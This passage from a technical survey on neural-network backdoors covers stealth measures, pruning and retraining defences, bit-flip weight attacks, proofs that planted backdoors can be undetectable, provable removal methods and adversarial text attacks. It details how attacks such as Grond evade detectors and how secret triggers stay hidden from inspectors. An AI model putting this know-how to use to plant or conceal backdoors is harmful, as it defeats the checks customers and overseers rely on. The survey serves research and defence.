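Xu and colleagues tested twelve attacks, and each failed against at least one defence that prunes or retrains the network. They used TAC to explain why. In a late layer with 512 channels, a few channels responded to the trigger far more strongly than the rest. For ten of the attacks, removing the channels whose TAC exceeded a suitable threshold erased the backdoor and left clean accuracy high. This test requires knowing the trigger, so an ordinary inspector can't run it, but two practical defences exploit the same weakness. CLP removes channels with an unusually high UCLC and needs no data. FT-SAM retrains the network on a few clean images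 in a way that shrinks outlying weights.

| Attack, CIFAR-10 | Success rate without defence | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 49.0% | 2.8% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| BppAttack | 99.9% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 97.8% | 24.0% |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7% | 99.6% | 22.4% |
| Grond (Xu and colleagues) | 98.0% | 87.9% | 80.1% |

WaNet and BppAttack have triggers that are hard to see, and Adap-Blend was designed to leave no cluster in the activations. FT-SAM still cut the success rates of all twelve existing attacks, including these three, to 24% or less, while lowering clean accuracy by up to 3 points.

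The result is less clear-cut on larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, with a different network, Xu and colleagues tested FT-SAM, CLP and one other defence against eight existing attacks. One attack, AdvDoor, still had a success rate of at least 61% against each defence. A customer can apply these defences to every network as a precaution, but they repair a network without detecting whether anyone has tampered with it.

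Grond adds a stealth constraint on the weights during training, so that no channel's UCLC stays far above the average for its layer. After FT-SAM on one type of network, the same trigger had a success rate of 92.0% with the constraint and 2.4% without it. Pruning by TAC also stopped working well, because removing the channels that responded to the trigger damaged clean accuracy. Five detectors that examine finished networks flagged at most 5 of 20 Grond networks at any poisoning rate.

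Adding the constraint to existing attacks helped most of them against another pruning defence. WaNet and BppAttack gained little, which would be expected if faint triggers need a strong response inside the network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports another backdoor in the weights that kept a high success rate against every defence tested. It builds on the work on provable undetectability covered in the next section.

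### Ten attacks measured in three places

Tajalli and colleagues asked whether attacks that leave small traces in one place also leave small traces elsewhere. They ran ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They tested nine of the attacks at two poisoning rates, usually 5% and 0.3%. The tenth, DFBA, edits a trained network and uses no poisoned data. The 76 resulting configurations all used the convolutional network ResNet18. As checks, they also ran tests on VGG16 and the transformer ViT-Small.

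The study uses 16 measures, and one from each place is enough to show the idea:

- **Inputs:** the L2 size of the change that the trigger makes to an image.
- **Activations:** the silhouette score, which shows how far poisoned and clean images separate.
- **Weights:** the highest UCLC in the network, which shows whether any channel is unusually sensitive.

The input measures are only stand-ins for human judgement, with the weaknesses described earlier. Tajalli and colleagues oriented every measure so that a higher value meant a larger footprint, ranked the configurations by each measure, and calculated the rank correlation for every pair. The table shows the average correlations, with each dataset treated separately in the first column of figures and all 76 configurations pooled in the second.

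| Measures compared | Within datasets | Pooled | 95% interval, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with input | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Activation with activation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Weight with weight | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input with activation | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input with weight | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Activation with weight | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

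The study's title suggests a trade-off in which fainter triggers leave stronger traces inside the network. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, since the interval for inputs and weights includes zero. The intervals are wide because configurations of the same attack share a trigger, which makes the sample closer to ten attacks than to 76 independent cases. There is much stronger evidence for the more modest conclusion that measures of the same place agree with each other more than measures of different places do, by 0.50 on average, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.62. Knowing only how faint a trigger is therefore reveals very little about the activations or the weights.

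The next table gives each attack's average footprint on a scale from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest) among the configurations on the same dataset.

| Attack | Trigger | Inputs | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Blended picture | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Coarser colours | **0.15** | 0.67 | 0.70 |
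| Adap-Patch | Several patches | 0.57 | **0.23** | 0.52 |
| Adap-Blend | Blended picture | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus | Optimised noise | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond | Optimised noise | 0.42 | 0.33 | **0.19** |
| DFST | Style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

No attack has the smallest footprint in all three columns. Grond comes closest to having a small footprint in every column, though its input footprint is only slightly below the middle of the range.

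Grond's low score for weights should be read with care. The attack directly limits UCLC, one of the measures used to score it. Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek co-wrote the study and also helped to design Grond. The scoring treats zero as the ideal, but on CIFAR-10 the highest UCLC was 6.09 in the clean network, 6.59 in a BadNets network and 3.60 in a Grond network. Grond therefore counts as stealthier than BadNets even though its value is further from the clean network's. Grond's value stayed between 3.44 and 4.60 in 15 runs, so chance doesn't explain the gap. An inspector with several clean networks for comparison might find a value that low suspicious.

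The weight measures also rank attacks differently from one another. DFBA routes its backdoor through a single channel in each layer, and on CIFAR-10 its TAC was 413, while no other attack exceeded 15. A third measure multiplies each channel's response to the trigger by its influence and averages the result over the last convolutional layer. It puts DFBA below BadNets and BppAttack because the average dilutes one extreme channel. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks from new random starting weights, their UCLC ranking changed almost at random.

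The study has fewer results for the other architectures. On VGG16, the activation measures ranked eight attacks in much the same order as on ResNet18, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but only three attacks have weight measurements. UCLC and TAC are defined for channels, so the study has no weight results for the transformer.

### Backdoors that are quiet because they failed

The smallest traces often come from attacks that failed. With 0.3% of Imagenette poisoned, BppAttack had a success rate of 1%, and both its TAC and one of its activation measures were the lowest of any attack on that dataset. The network had not learned to respond to the trigger, so triggered images produced ordinary activations. A network with no backdoor would show even smaller traces. The size of a trace is therefore no guide to stealth unless it is reported with the attack's success rate.

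Tajalli and colleagues checked whether failed attacks had distorted their results by dropping the 15 configurations with a success rate below 60%, and then all 25 below 80%. The same attacks still had the smallest footprints, but the stricter threshold left Adap-Patch and Grond with only one configuration each, so the researchers retrained each attack 14 more times on CIFAR-10. Adap-Patch reached 80% success in 13 of its 15 runs, and its silhouette score never rose above 0.20, while the best of 28 comparison networks scored 0.37.

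Attackers face little trade-off between success and a small footprint in the inputs, since BppAttack and DFBA can achieve both. In the activations and weights, however, the configurations with the smallest footprints had lower success rates, which is consistent with what Qi and colleagues found when they strengthened their countermeasure.

Evading a defence is an equally poor definition of stealth. Tajalli and colleagues compared the footprints with the results of ten defences, after allowing for the dataset and each attack's original success rate. For defences that examine inputs, the results mostly tracked the input measures. For those that examine activations, they tracked the activation measures, and for those that prune or repair the network, the weight measures. No measure predicted the results of all ten. A defence can miss an attack because it checks the wrong place or uses a badly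 chosen threshold, as activation clustering did with Blend, but the attack still leaves a trace that another defence could find.

### Limits on how far the weights may move

Some attacks skip the training data and alter the weights of a finished network, often by flipping individual bits in the computer's memory. Papers on these attacks limit the weight change much as others limit a change to an image:

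| Work | Limit on the weights | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *Fault Sneaking Attack* | Number of changed weights (L0) or overall size of the change (L2), as small as possible | Easier to carry out, less influence on the network |
| *Targeted Attack … Limited Weight Bits* | At most k flipped bits | Speed, and avoiding detectors that watch the hardware |
| *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations …?* | Largest change to any weight (L∞) | Extends the idea of a small perturbation to weights |
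| *TFL* | Each changed weight stays within its layer's existing range | Keeps the network from crashing |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, wanted a few chosen images to get wrong labels and all others to keep theirs. They count only the second condition as stealth and describe the small weight change as a matter of efficiency. Their attack lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on MNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR, and it could handle only about ten chosen images at once. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, changed the label of a single ImageNet picture with 7.37 flipped bits on average, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.09%. Their limit on bit flips is meant to evade a different kind of inspection, by software that detects unusual memory activity during the attack.

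*Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) comes closest to setting a perturbation budget for weights, and also requires the network to keep its original predictions on inputs without the trigger. *TFL* (2026), an attack on language models, keeps altered weights within range because certain bit flips would otherwise produce infinite values. This may also let the weights pass a simple outlier check, though that isn't its stated purpose.

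As with images, the number of changes says little about their size. A weight of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format can change in very different ways when one bit flips:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping one bit is enough to plant a backdoor in a full-precision network, with an average success rate of 99.6% and an average accuracy loss of 0.06%.

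A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) removed 99.8% of a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by flipping the signs of two weights. Yet in many of the 48 networks they tested, flipping up to 100,000 signs at random had little effect. In one network, a single well-chosen flip in the first ten layers removed 93.9% of the accuracy, while one in the last ten layers removed 0.01%. Errors in an early filter spread because its output feeds every later layer.

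Changing more weights can affect the output less. A filter multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, so reversing the sign of one weight changes the output by −2wᵢxᵢ. If wᵢxᵢ is 3, the output falls by 6, but it falls by only 1 if the attacker also reverses a neighbouring weight whose product is −2.5. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but none of the model's answers.

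Galil and colleagues call their attack stealthy because it alters few bits, though they accept that the victim may notice the loss of accuracy. By that definition, an attack can be stealthy even if the network stops working. Limits on changes to the weights and limits on changes in behaviour are separate constraints, so claims about each need separate evidence.

It is also unclear which checks a small weight change would evade. An inspector who has the original can detect even one flipped bit by comparing hashes, provided they hash the copy in memory and not just the stored file. Without the original, an inspector can't measure how far the weights have moved. A small change helps mainly against checks that look for departures from what is normal, such as a scan of a network's overall weight statistics. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, notes that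 very fine or widely spread changes can evade such scans. It recommends combining the scans with digital signatures that show who supplied the network, though neither signatures nor hashes reveal a backdoor that the builder planted.

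## Backdoors proved hard or impossible to detect

The traces in the previous section all belonged to particular attacks, and an attacker who learns which trace reveals a backdoor can try to design a backdoor that doesn't leave that trace. For some kinds of network, cryptographers have proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient inspector could tell the tampered network from an untampered one, even with access to every weight. A 2026 theorem extends this to inspectors with unlimited computing time. But the networks in these proofs are more restricted than those in most attack papers, and some of the hidden backdoors give their owner little power.

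### What a proof of undetectability promises

A behavioural bound compares two particular networks on a chosen reference set, while undetectability compares two ways of making a network, honest training and tampered training. Honest training uses random numbers, so it could produce many different networks, as could tampered training. The inspector receives one network and must decide which process made it. The advantage of the inspector's test is its detection rate minus its false alarm rate.

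A backdoor is statistically undetectable if every possible test has an advantage close to zero, which means the total variation distance between the two distributions of networks is small. It is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has an advantage close to zero. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

An undetectable backdoored network may disagree with an honest one on a reference set as often as honestly trained networks disagree with one another. A network that agrees with the honest one on that set may still be detectable. For example, a network with the neuron that Tyukin and colleagues added could pass a secret test set, but counting its neurons would reveal the change.

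The inspector's access matters too. Here is one example of each kind, with the details below:

| Inspector's access | No efficient test works | No test works |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: queries only | Digital-signature backdoor (2022) | Same as the white-box example, since the weights determine every answer |
| White-box: all the weights | Random Fourier features (2022) | Frozen random first layer (2026) |

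All these guarantees are asymptotic. The best test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but this may imply little about a network of a particular size.

### The 2022 theorems

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

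Their first theorem applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The tampered classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest, and if it is, a hidden rule determines the output. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the tampered and original classifiers differ. The behavioural bound δ is therefore zero on every reference set that an efficient inspector could assemble. An inspector with unlimited time could find a difference by trying every possible signature.

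This proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as nearly all of cryptography does. But the signature check is in the network's weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it from someone who reads the weights.

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of networks, called random Fourier features. Such a network has one hidden layer, which applies a cosine to randomly weighted sums of the inputs. Training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient inspector can then tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

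This result assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. A similar theorem, under a different assumption, covers networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

The white-box backdoor has two weaknesses. The same trigger is added to every input, so anyone who sees one input with and without it can subtract one from the other to get the key. A later paper reports that outsiders can efficiently compute stronger adversarial examples against these networks than the key provides, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives its owner no advantage over a competent attacker.

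The theorems also affect proofs of robustness. Suppose a training method produces networks with no adversarial examples, and an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to the tampered network then has an adversarial example, yet no efficient procedure can tell it from a robust network. An efficient procedure that certified the honest networks would therefore wrongly certify the tampered ones too. Conversely, if a training method's networks do pass an efficient and sound certification test, nobody can undetectably plant a backdoor that works within the certified budget.

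Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard scientific Python libraries. They ran a handful of statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no difference from honest models. Their work is good evidence that the attack needs no special cryptographic software, but weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because other tests might still detect it. By default, their program also draws the weights from a distribution that only approximates the one in the theorem.

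### A backdoor that survives unlimited testing

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the limit on the inspector's computing time and allow many layers. Their theorem covers networks of the form

M(x) = g(Ax)

where x is a list of n input values, A is the first layer, which compresses them to m numbers, and g is the rest of the network. There are three conditions:

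- The weights in A are independent draws from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

A frozen random layer is a fairly reasonable design, since random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs. The second condition is more restrictive because it rules out an ordinary classifier, whose last layer reduces hundreds of activations to a few class scores. The demonstration network therefore produces an embedding, a list of numbers describing an image, which another program can use for comparison or classification.

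The backdoor is a secret pattern z, with +1 or −1 for each input value, that the first layer's matrix A maps to nearly zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the network gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, for any input x. Bogdanov and colleagues call such a pair colliding inputs.

In a collision, unlike an ordinary adversarial example, the network fails to distinguish different inputs. Tramèr and colleagues showed a similar failure by altering digits until people changed their answer but the network did not. Adding z once changes each pixel by only one level, which a network can reasonably ignore. But larger multiples of z also nearly cancel, and the demonstration uses a scaled-up pattern. In a system that compares embeddings, the owner could make a heavily altered image match its original. The pattern doesn't let the owner choose a wrong answer or make two given photographs match.

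Honest networks contain colliding inputs too, as a rough count shows. For a random pattern, each of the m numbers in Az has a typical size of about √n. The chance that all m are smaller than this by a factor of 2^(n/m) is about

(1 / 2^(n/m))^m = 1 / 2ⁿ

There are 2ⁿ possible patterns, so we should expect about one to work. The attacker chooses the pattern first and draws the random weights to suit it. This adds nothing foreign to the network, but the attacker knows a collision that an honest trainer would have to search for.

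This procedure slightly favours matrices with many such patterns. If N(A) is the number of suitable patterns for a matrix A, tampering multiplies the probability of drawing A by N(A), apart from a constant. The distortion is therefore small if N(A) is nearly the same for most matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues measure it with a relative of KL divergence,

D₂ = ln( average of N(A)² / (average of N(A))² )

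and the total variation distance is at most √(D₂/2). When m is large but much smaller than n, they show that the distance is at most about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Everything after the first layer is identical in the two training programs, so it can't make the networks easier to tell apart. This would still be true if training went on to change the first layer, but then the secret pattern might stop working.

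The √(m/n) limit is nearly exact, because a simple test comes close to it. The inspector squares all the first-layer weights and adds them up. In an honest network the sum averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). In a tampered one it is lower by about m, because each of the m rows of weights has almost no component along z. The gap is √(m/(2n)) standard deviations, which gives the following advantages:

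| Compression, n/m | Advantage of the sum-of-squares test | Collision closer than typical by about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 points | 8 times |
| 10 | 9 points | 1,000 times |
| 100 | 3 points | 10³⁰ times |

Stronger compression makes the backdoor both harder to detect and more powerful. The middle column gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance, since other tests may do better.

The demonstration network compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so n/m is about 3. At a 3% false alarm rate, the simple test would catch about 7% of tampered networks of this size. The test is therefore little use on a single network, but across 100 tampered networks from the same supplier, each with its own random first layer, the gap between tampered and clean networks would grow to about four standard deviations.

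Bogdanov and colleagues measure the backdoor's strength by comparing the closest collision an outsider can find with the ones the owner can produce. The strength they guarantee is roughly 2^(n/m) divided by √(nm) and by the amount the later layers distort distances. For the demonstration network, 2^(n/m) is about 8 and √(nm) is about 448, so the formula guarantees no advantage. Depth weakens the guarantee further, because each layer with the standard leaky ReLU divides it by another factor of 100. The demonstration does show that a network meeting the conditions can be useful. A simple classifier using its embeddings labelled 89% of clothing images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

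In separate experiments on a single layer, with 100 inputs compressed to 10, 20 or 30 numbers, the planted collisions were about a billion times closer than typical. Three search algorithms found none that were comparably close. But the planted collisions are much closer than the theorem allows at this size, and Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that this means the tampered and honest matrices are no longer statistically close. They consider it plausible that every test able to tell the matrices apart would take too long, but they have not proved it.

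The two distributions are close as a matter of probability, without any cryptographic assumption, but the owner's advantage over outsiders depends on lattice problems being hard. If someone found a fast algorithm for those problems, the tampered network would be no easier to recognise, but outsiders might find equally good collisions in both tampered and honest networks. The secret would then give the owner little advantage. The damage would be greater for random Fourier features, because the proof that nobody can detect the backdoor would fail.

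### Ordinary image classifiers

Two 2026 papers describe attempts to achieve white-box undetectability in networks that people use in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from a trained classifier and alter only the layers after its image encoder. They add random noise to some of the weights, with slightly more variation along a secret direction that involves few of the layer's inputs. Finding such a direction is a sparse PCA problem, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve when the extra variation is weak enough.

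A trained network is a single object, so there is no obvious distribution of honest networks to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues construct one by adding noise to the same classifier without the backdoor's secret direction. They prove that if sparse PCA is hard and the classifier decides most images by a comfortable margin, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from this noisy reference. The reference gave the same answer as the original classifier on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

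*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that nobody's training produces weights with this added noise. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that this doesn't matter. They say the reference behaves like the original, so any sound detector must classify it as clean and therefore pass the backdoored network too. This argument holds for a detector that must judge every conceivable network correctly. A practical inspector could instead reject every network that shows signs of added noise, including clean ones. This would cause few false alarms if honest suppliers don't add noise to their weights.

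The measured accuracies point to a more basic problem:

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, noisy reference | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and on ResNet-18 it would usually separate the backdoored network from the reference. The backdoor is therefore detectable at this size, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem only says that every test's advantage vanishes as the layers get wider. The attack does much better on the vision transformer. Three published detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the networks and image collections, which is worse than a simple accuracy test would have done on ResNet-18.

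*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* strengthens a direction that the network has already learned and that separates two classes. This makes the attack effective, but the proof of undetectability no longer holds because an inspector can estimate the direction instead of searching for a random one. The paper therefore only conjectures that no practical test would detect the backdoor. It also assumes that the customer can't train clean networks for comparison.

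Its experiments should be read with similar caution, because the trigger also works on clean networks. On a clean ResNet-18, it turned 33% of ships into trucks, and the backdoor raised this to 93%. On a vision transformer, it turned 91% of cars into trucks without a backdoor and 95% with one, so the backdoor added little that needed hiding. Resistance to defences was also uneven. Limiting the size of the weights cut one attack's success rate from 88% to 35%, and pruning cut another's from 98% to 44%.

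| Work | Proved | Conjectured | Only tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Statistical closeness; the owner's advantage, if lattice problems are hard | Much stronger backdoors stay hidden from efficient tests | Outsiders' failure to find collisions at small sizes |
| Choudhary and colleagues | No efficient test separates the network from a noisy reference, if sparse PCA is hard | – | Attack success, evasion of three detectors, survival of retraining |
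| *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* | Nothing for these networks | No practical test works | Attack success, resistance to defences |

A 2024 method covers more general networks. It uses program obfuscation, which scrambles a program while preserving what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the method remains far from practical and that even the honest networks in its proof must contain obfuscated circuits.

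### What poisoned labels cannot hide

All the white-box attacks above need control of the random numbers or the weights. An attacker who can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data can do less. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether such an attacker could plant a rule for recognising triggers that nobody else could work out, just as nobody can work out a signing key from signatures.

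Poisoned labels can't teach a network a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. If training on the poisoned examples makes the network apply the rule, a defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it affects the weights only through the poisoned labels.

This result is about reconstructing the trigger rule and doesn't give the defender a way to notice the backdoor. The defender must already have inputs marked as triggered or not, in the same mix the attacker used, and Kaneko accepts that an attacker can make such examples hard to obtain. The theorem also excludes training images optimised against the secret rule, so it doesn't settle what more elaborate clean-label attacks can hide.

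### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The pruning and retraining defences in the previous section can disable a backdoor that nobody has detected, but they come without a guarantee. The 2022 paper shows how badly retraining can fail. An attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function and ordinary gradient-based retraining changes none of its weights. (A network whose gradients are all zero would look very odd to anyone who checked.)

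A customer can in principle prevent the random Fourier features and frozen-layer backdoors, because the attacker tampers only with random numbers. The customer can supply those numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier used them. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the proof doesn't help a customer who relies on the supplier to decide how to train the network.

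Another defence is to run the network on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise. A supplier who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger trigger, and adding enough noise to neutralise that trigger may also spoil the network's answers to ordinary inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, look for provable methods of removing backdoors. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. The technique comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers, wrapping round at some maximum as a clock does, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for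 x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. If errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong.

The same method works on a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To label an input that an attacker may have chosen, the defender queries the model only at two other points on a straight line through that input, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The two answers give the slope along the line, which the defender uses to predict the answer for the original input. The defender repeats this and takes the median prediction. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs will seldom affect the random points. Adding noise around the suspicious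 input lacks this protection, because the attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen target.

The basic version needs a very accurate model, because small errors at the two random points grow as the line extends to the original input. To guarantee an answer within 0.1 for an input with 784 values, the model must be accurate to within 0.1 / (20 × 784), or about 0.000006, on nearly all inputs. A refined version reduces this growth if the errors in the true labels are harmless random noise.

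A second method produces an entire cleaned model. It works when a few simple patterns in yes-or-no inputs largely determine the right answer, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspicious model only to identify which patterns matter, then uses trusted data to measure their effects. The cleaned model has almost exactly the same distribution whichever accurate model the supplier delivered, so a backdoor does not carry over to it.

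The security definition assumes nothing about the supplier's model that the customer can't check. The model has to be accurate on average, and the customer can confirm this with a modest number of trusted examples. The cleaned answers can still be wrong on some inputs, but the supplier can no longer choose which inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs that backdoors can be removed securely rest on a demanding assumption, that the true answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or functions with a few dominant patterns, and that the inputs have a known distribution. Nobody has shown that traffic signs or photographs fit any of these cases. The method for linear functions works because the answers at two random points determine the answer at a third, and there is no known way to work out what one photograph shows from a classifier's answers about other photographs chosen at random.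 Goldwasser and colleagues don't know a general condition for when secure removal is possible, and they describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

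## Text and language models

Pixel values lie on a scale, so an attacker can raise one by a single level, a change that may go unnoticed. Words have no such scale. A program can number them, but the numbering is arbitrary, so words with consecutive numbers need not be similar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different pieces of text are never entirely indistinguishable.

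The number of changed words is only a weak measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Inserting "not" into "The film was good" reverses the meaning with one added word, while replacing two words to get "The movie was great" leaves it nearly the same.

### Substitutes for a norm

Attacks on text classifiers therefore use several other limits, often together. The number of edits is the closest equivalent to a pixel norm. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of characters or words needed to turn one text into the other.

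Two further limits concern meaning. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

(u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in much the same sentences, so their vectors can be close too, and some attacks use vectors that somebody has adjusted to push opposites apart. Sentence similarity applies the same formula to vectors that represent whole sentences.

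A grammar limit rejects changes that add errors, usually by running a grammar checker. The last limit, perplexity, measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If the n tokens of a text had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

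A filter that scores the perplexity of whole documents can miss a strange word that a token-by-token filter would catch. If every token in a text has a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Replacing one token in a ten-token sentence with a one-in-a-million token, while the other probabilities stay the same, raises the perplexity to 59. In a 1,000-token document, the same replacement raises it only to 20.2.

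| Limit | Inspector it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | Someone comparing the text with the original | An inserted "not" |
| Word vectors | A reader checking the meaning (as a stand-in) | Near-synonyms that don't fit the sentence |
| Sentence similarity | The same reader | A small change that matters a lot |
| Grammar | A proofreader or grammar checker | A correct sentence with a new meaning |
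| Perplexity | An automatic input filter | A trigger made of ordinary words |

The limits on grammar and perplexity come closest to the checks a real inspector might run. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that a grammar checker easily detects ungrammatical attacks. Perplexity filters are more prone to false alarms because real text contains many oddities, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

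The limits that matter depend on the attacker, as they do for images. Morris and colleagues give the example of a plagiarist, whose paper has to stay grammatical.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Most of the texts were film or business reviews that the classifier had to label as positive or negative. They asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the threshold. Earlier studies had often asked how "similar" the original and altered texts were, but two sentences can seem similar because they share most of their words.

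Neither attack reached that threshold, with TextFooler averaging 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. TextFooler, for example, changed "great character interaction" to "gargantuan character interaction". According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the originals.

They then tightened TextFooler's limits by raising the minimum similarity to 0.9 for word vectors and 0.98 for sentences, and by rejecting any change that the grammar checker flagged. They had chosen the two thresholds with the help of human ratings.

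| Reviews | Meaning preserved (1 to 5) | Texts with added grammar errors | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 52.8% → 0% | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 61.2% → 0% | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Movie Review | 3.37 → 4.18 | 28.3% → 0% | 86.6% → 10.6% |

The zeros are guaranteed because the attack used the same checker that counted the errors. The last column shows that most of the original success depended on changes that people didn't accept as preserving the meaning. When the researchers dropped only the word-vector limit, success on Yelp went back up to 74.6%. Dropping only the grammar check raised it to just 5.8%, so that check reduced success very little once the words had to be real synonyms.

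Readers also sorted a shuffled mix of sentences from the Movie Review set into real and altered. They were right 69.2% of the time under the original limits and 58.8% under the tighter ones, compared with 50% for guessing. If half the sentences were altered, these accuracies mean that readers flagged altered sentences more often than real ones by 38 percentage points under the original limits and 18 points under the tighter ones.

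A success rate on text therefore means little without the thresholds the attack had to meet. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same thresholds to both, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better.

A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), reached a similar conclusion. It surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts, some original and the rest produced by nine attacks. It found that the changes altered how people understood the texts and that most earlier work had neglected human judgement.

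Newer attacks can have a language model rewrite whole passages, which may help preserve their meaning. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) had annotators compare rewritten abstracts of scientific papers with the originals, and found no significant difference in how well adversarial and ordinary paraphrases preserved the meaning. This result doesn't prove that there is no difference.

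Many papers now use a language model to judge altered text. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o scored altered film reviews from five attacks at 61% to 66% for preserved meaning but 28% to 38% for fluency. *SPARTA* (2025) calls the reliability of such scores an open question and combines them with a sentence-similarity threshold. Agreement between two automatic measures isn't evidence of how human readers would judge the text.

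### When the output is a distribution

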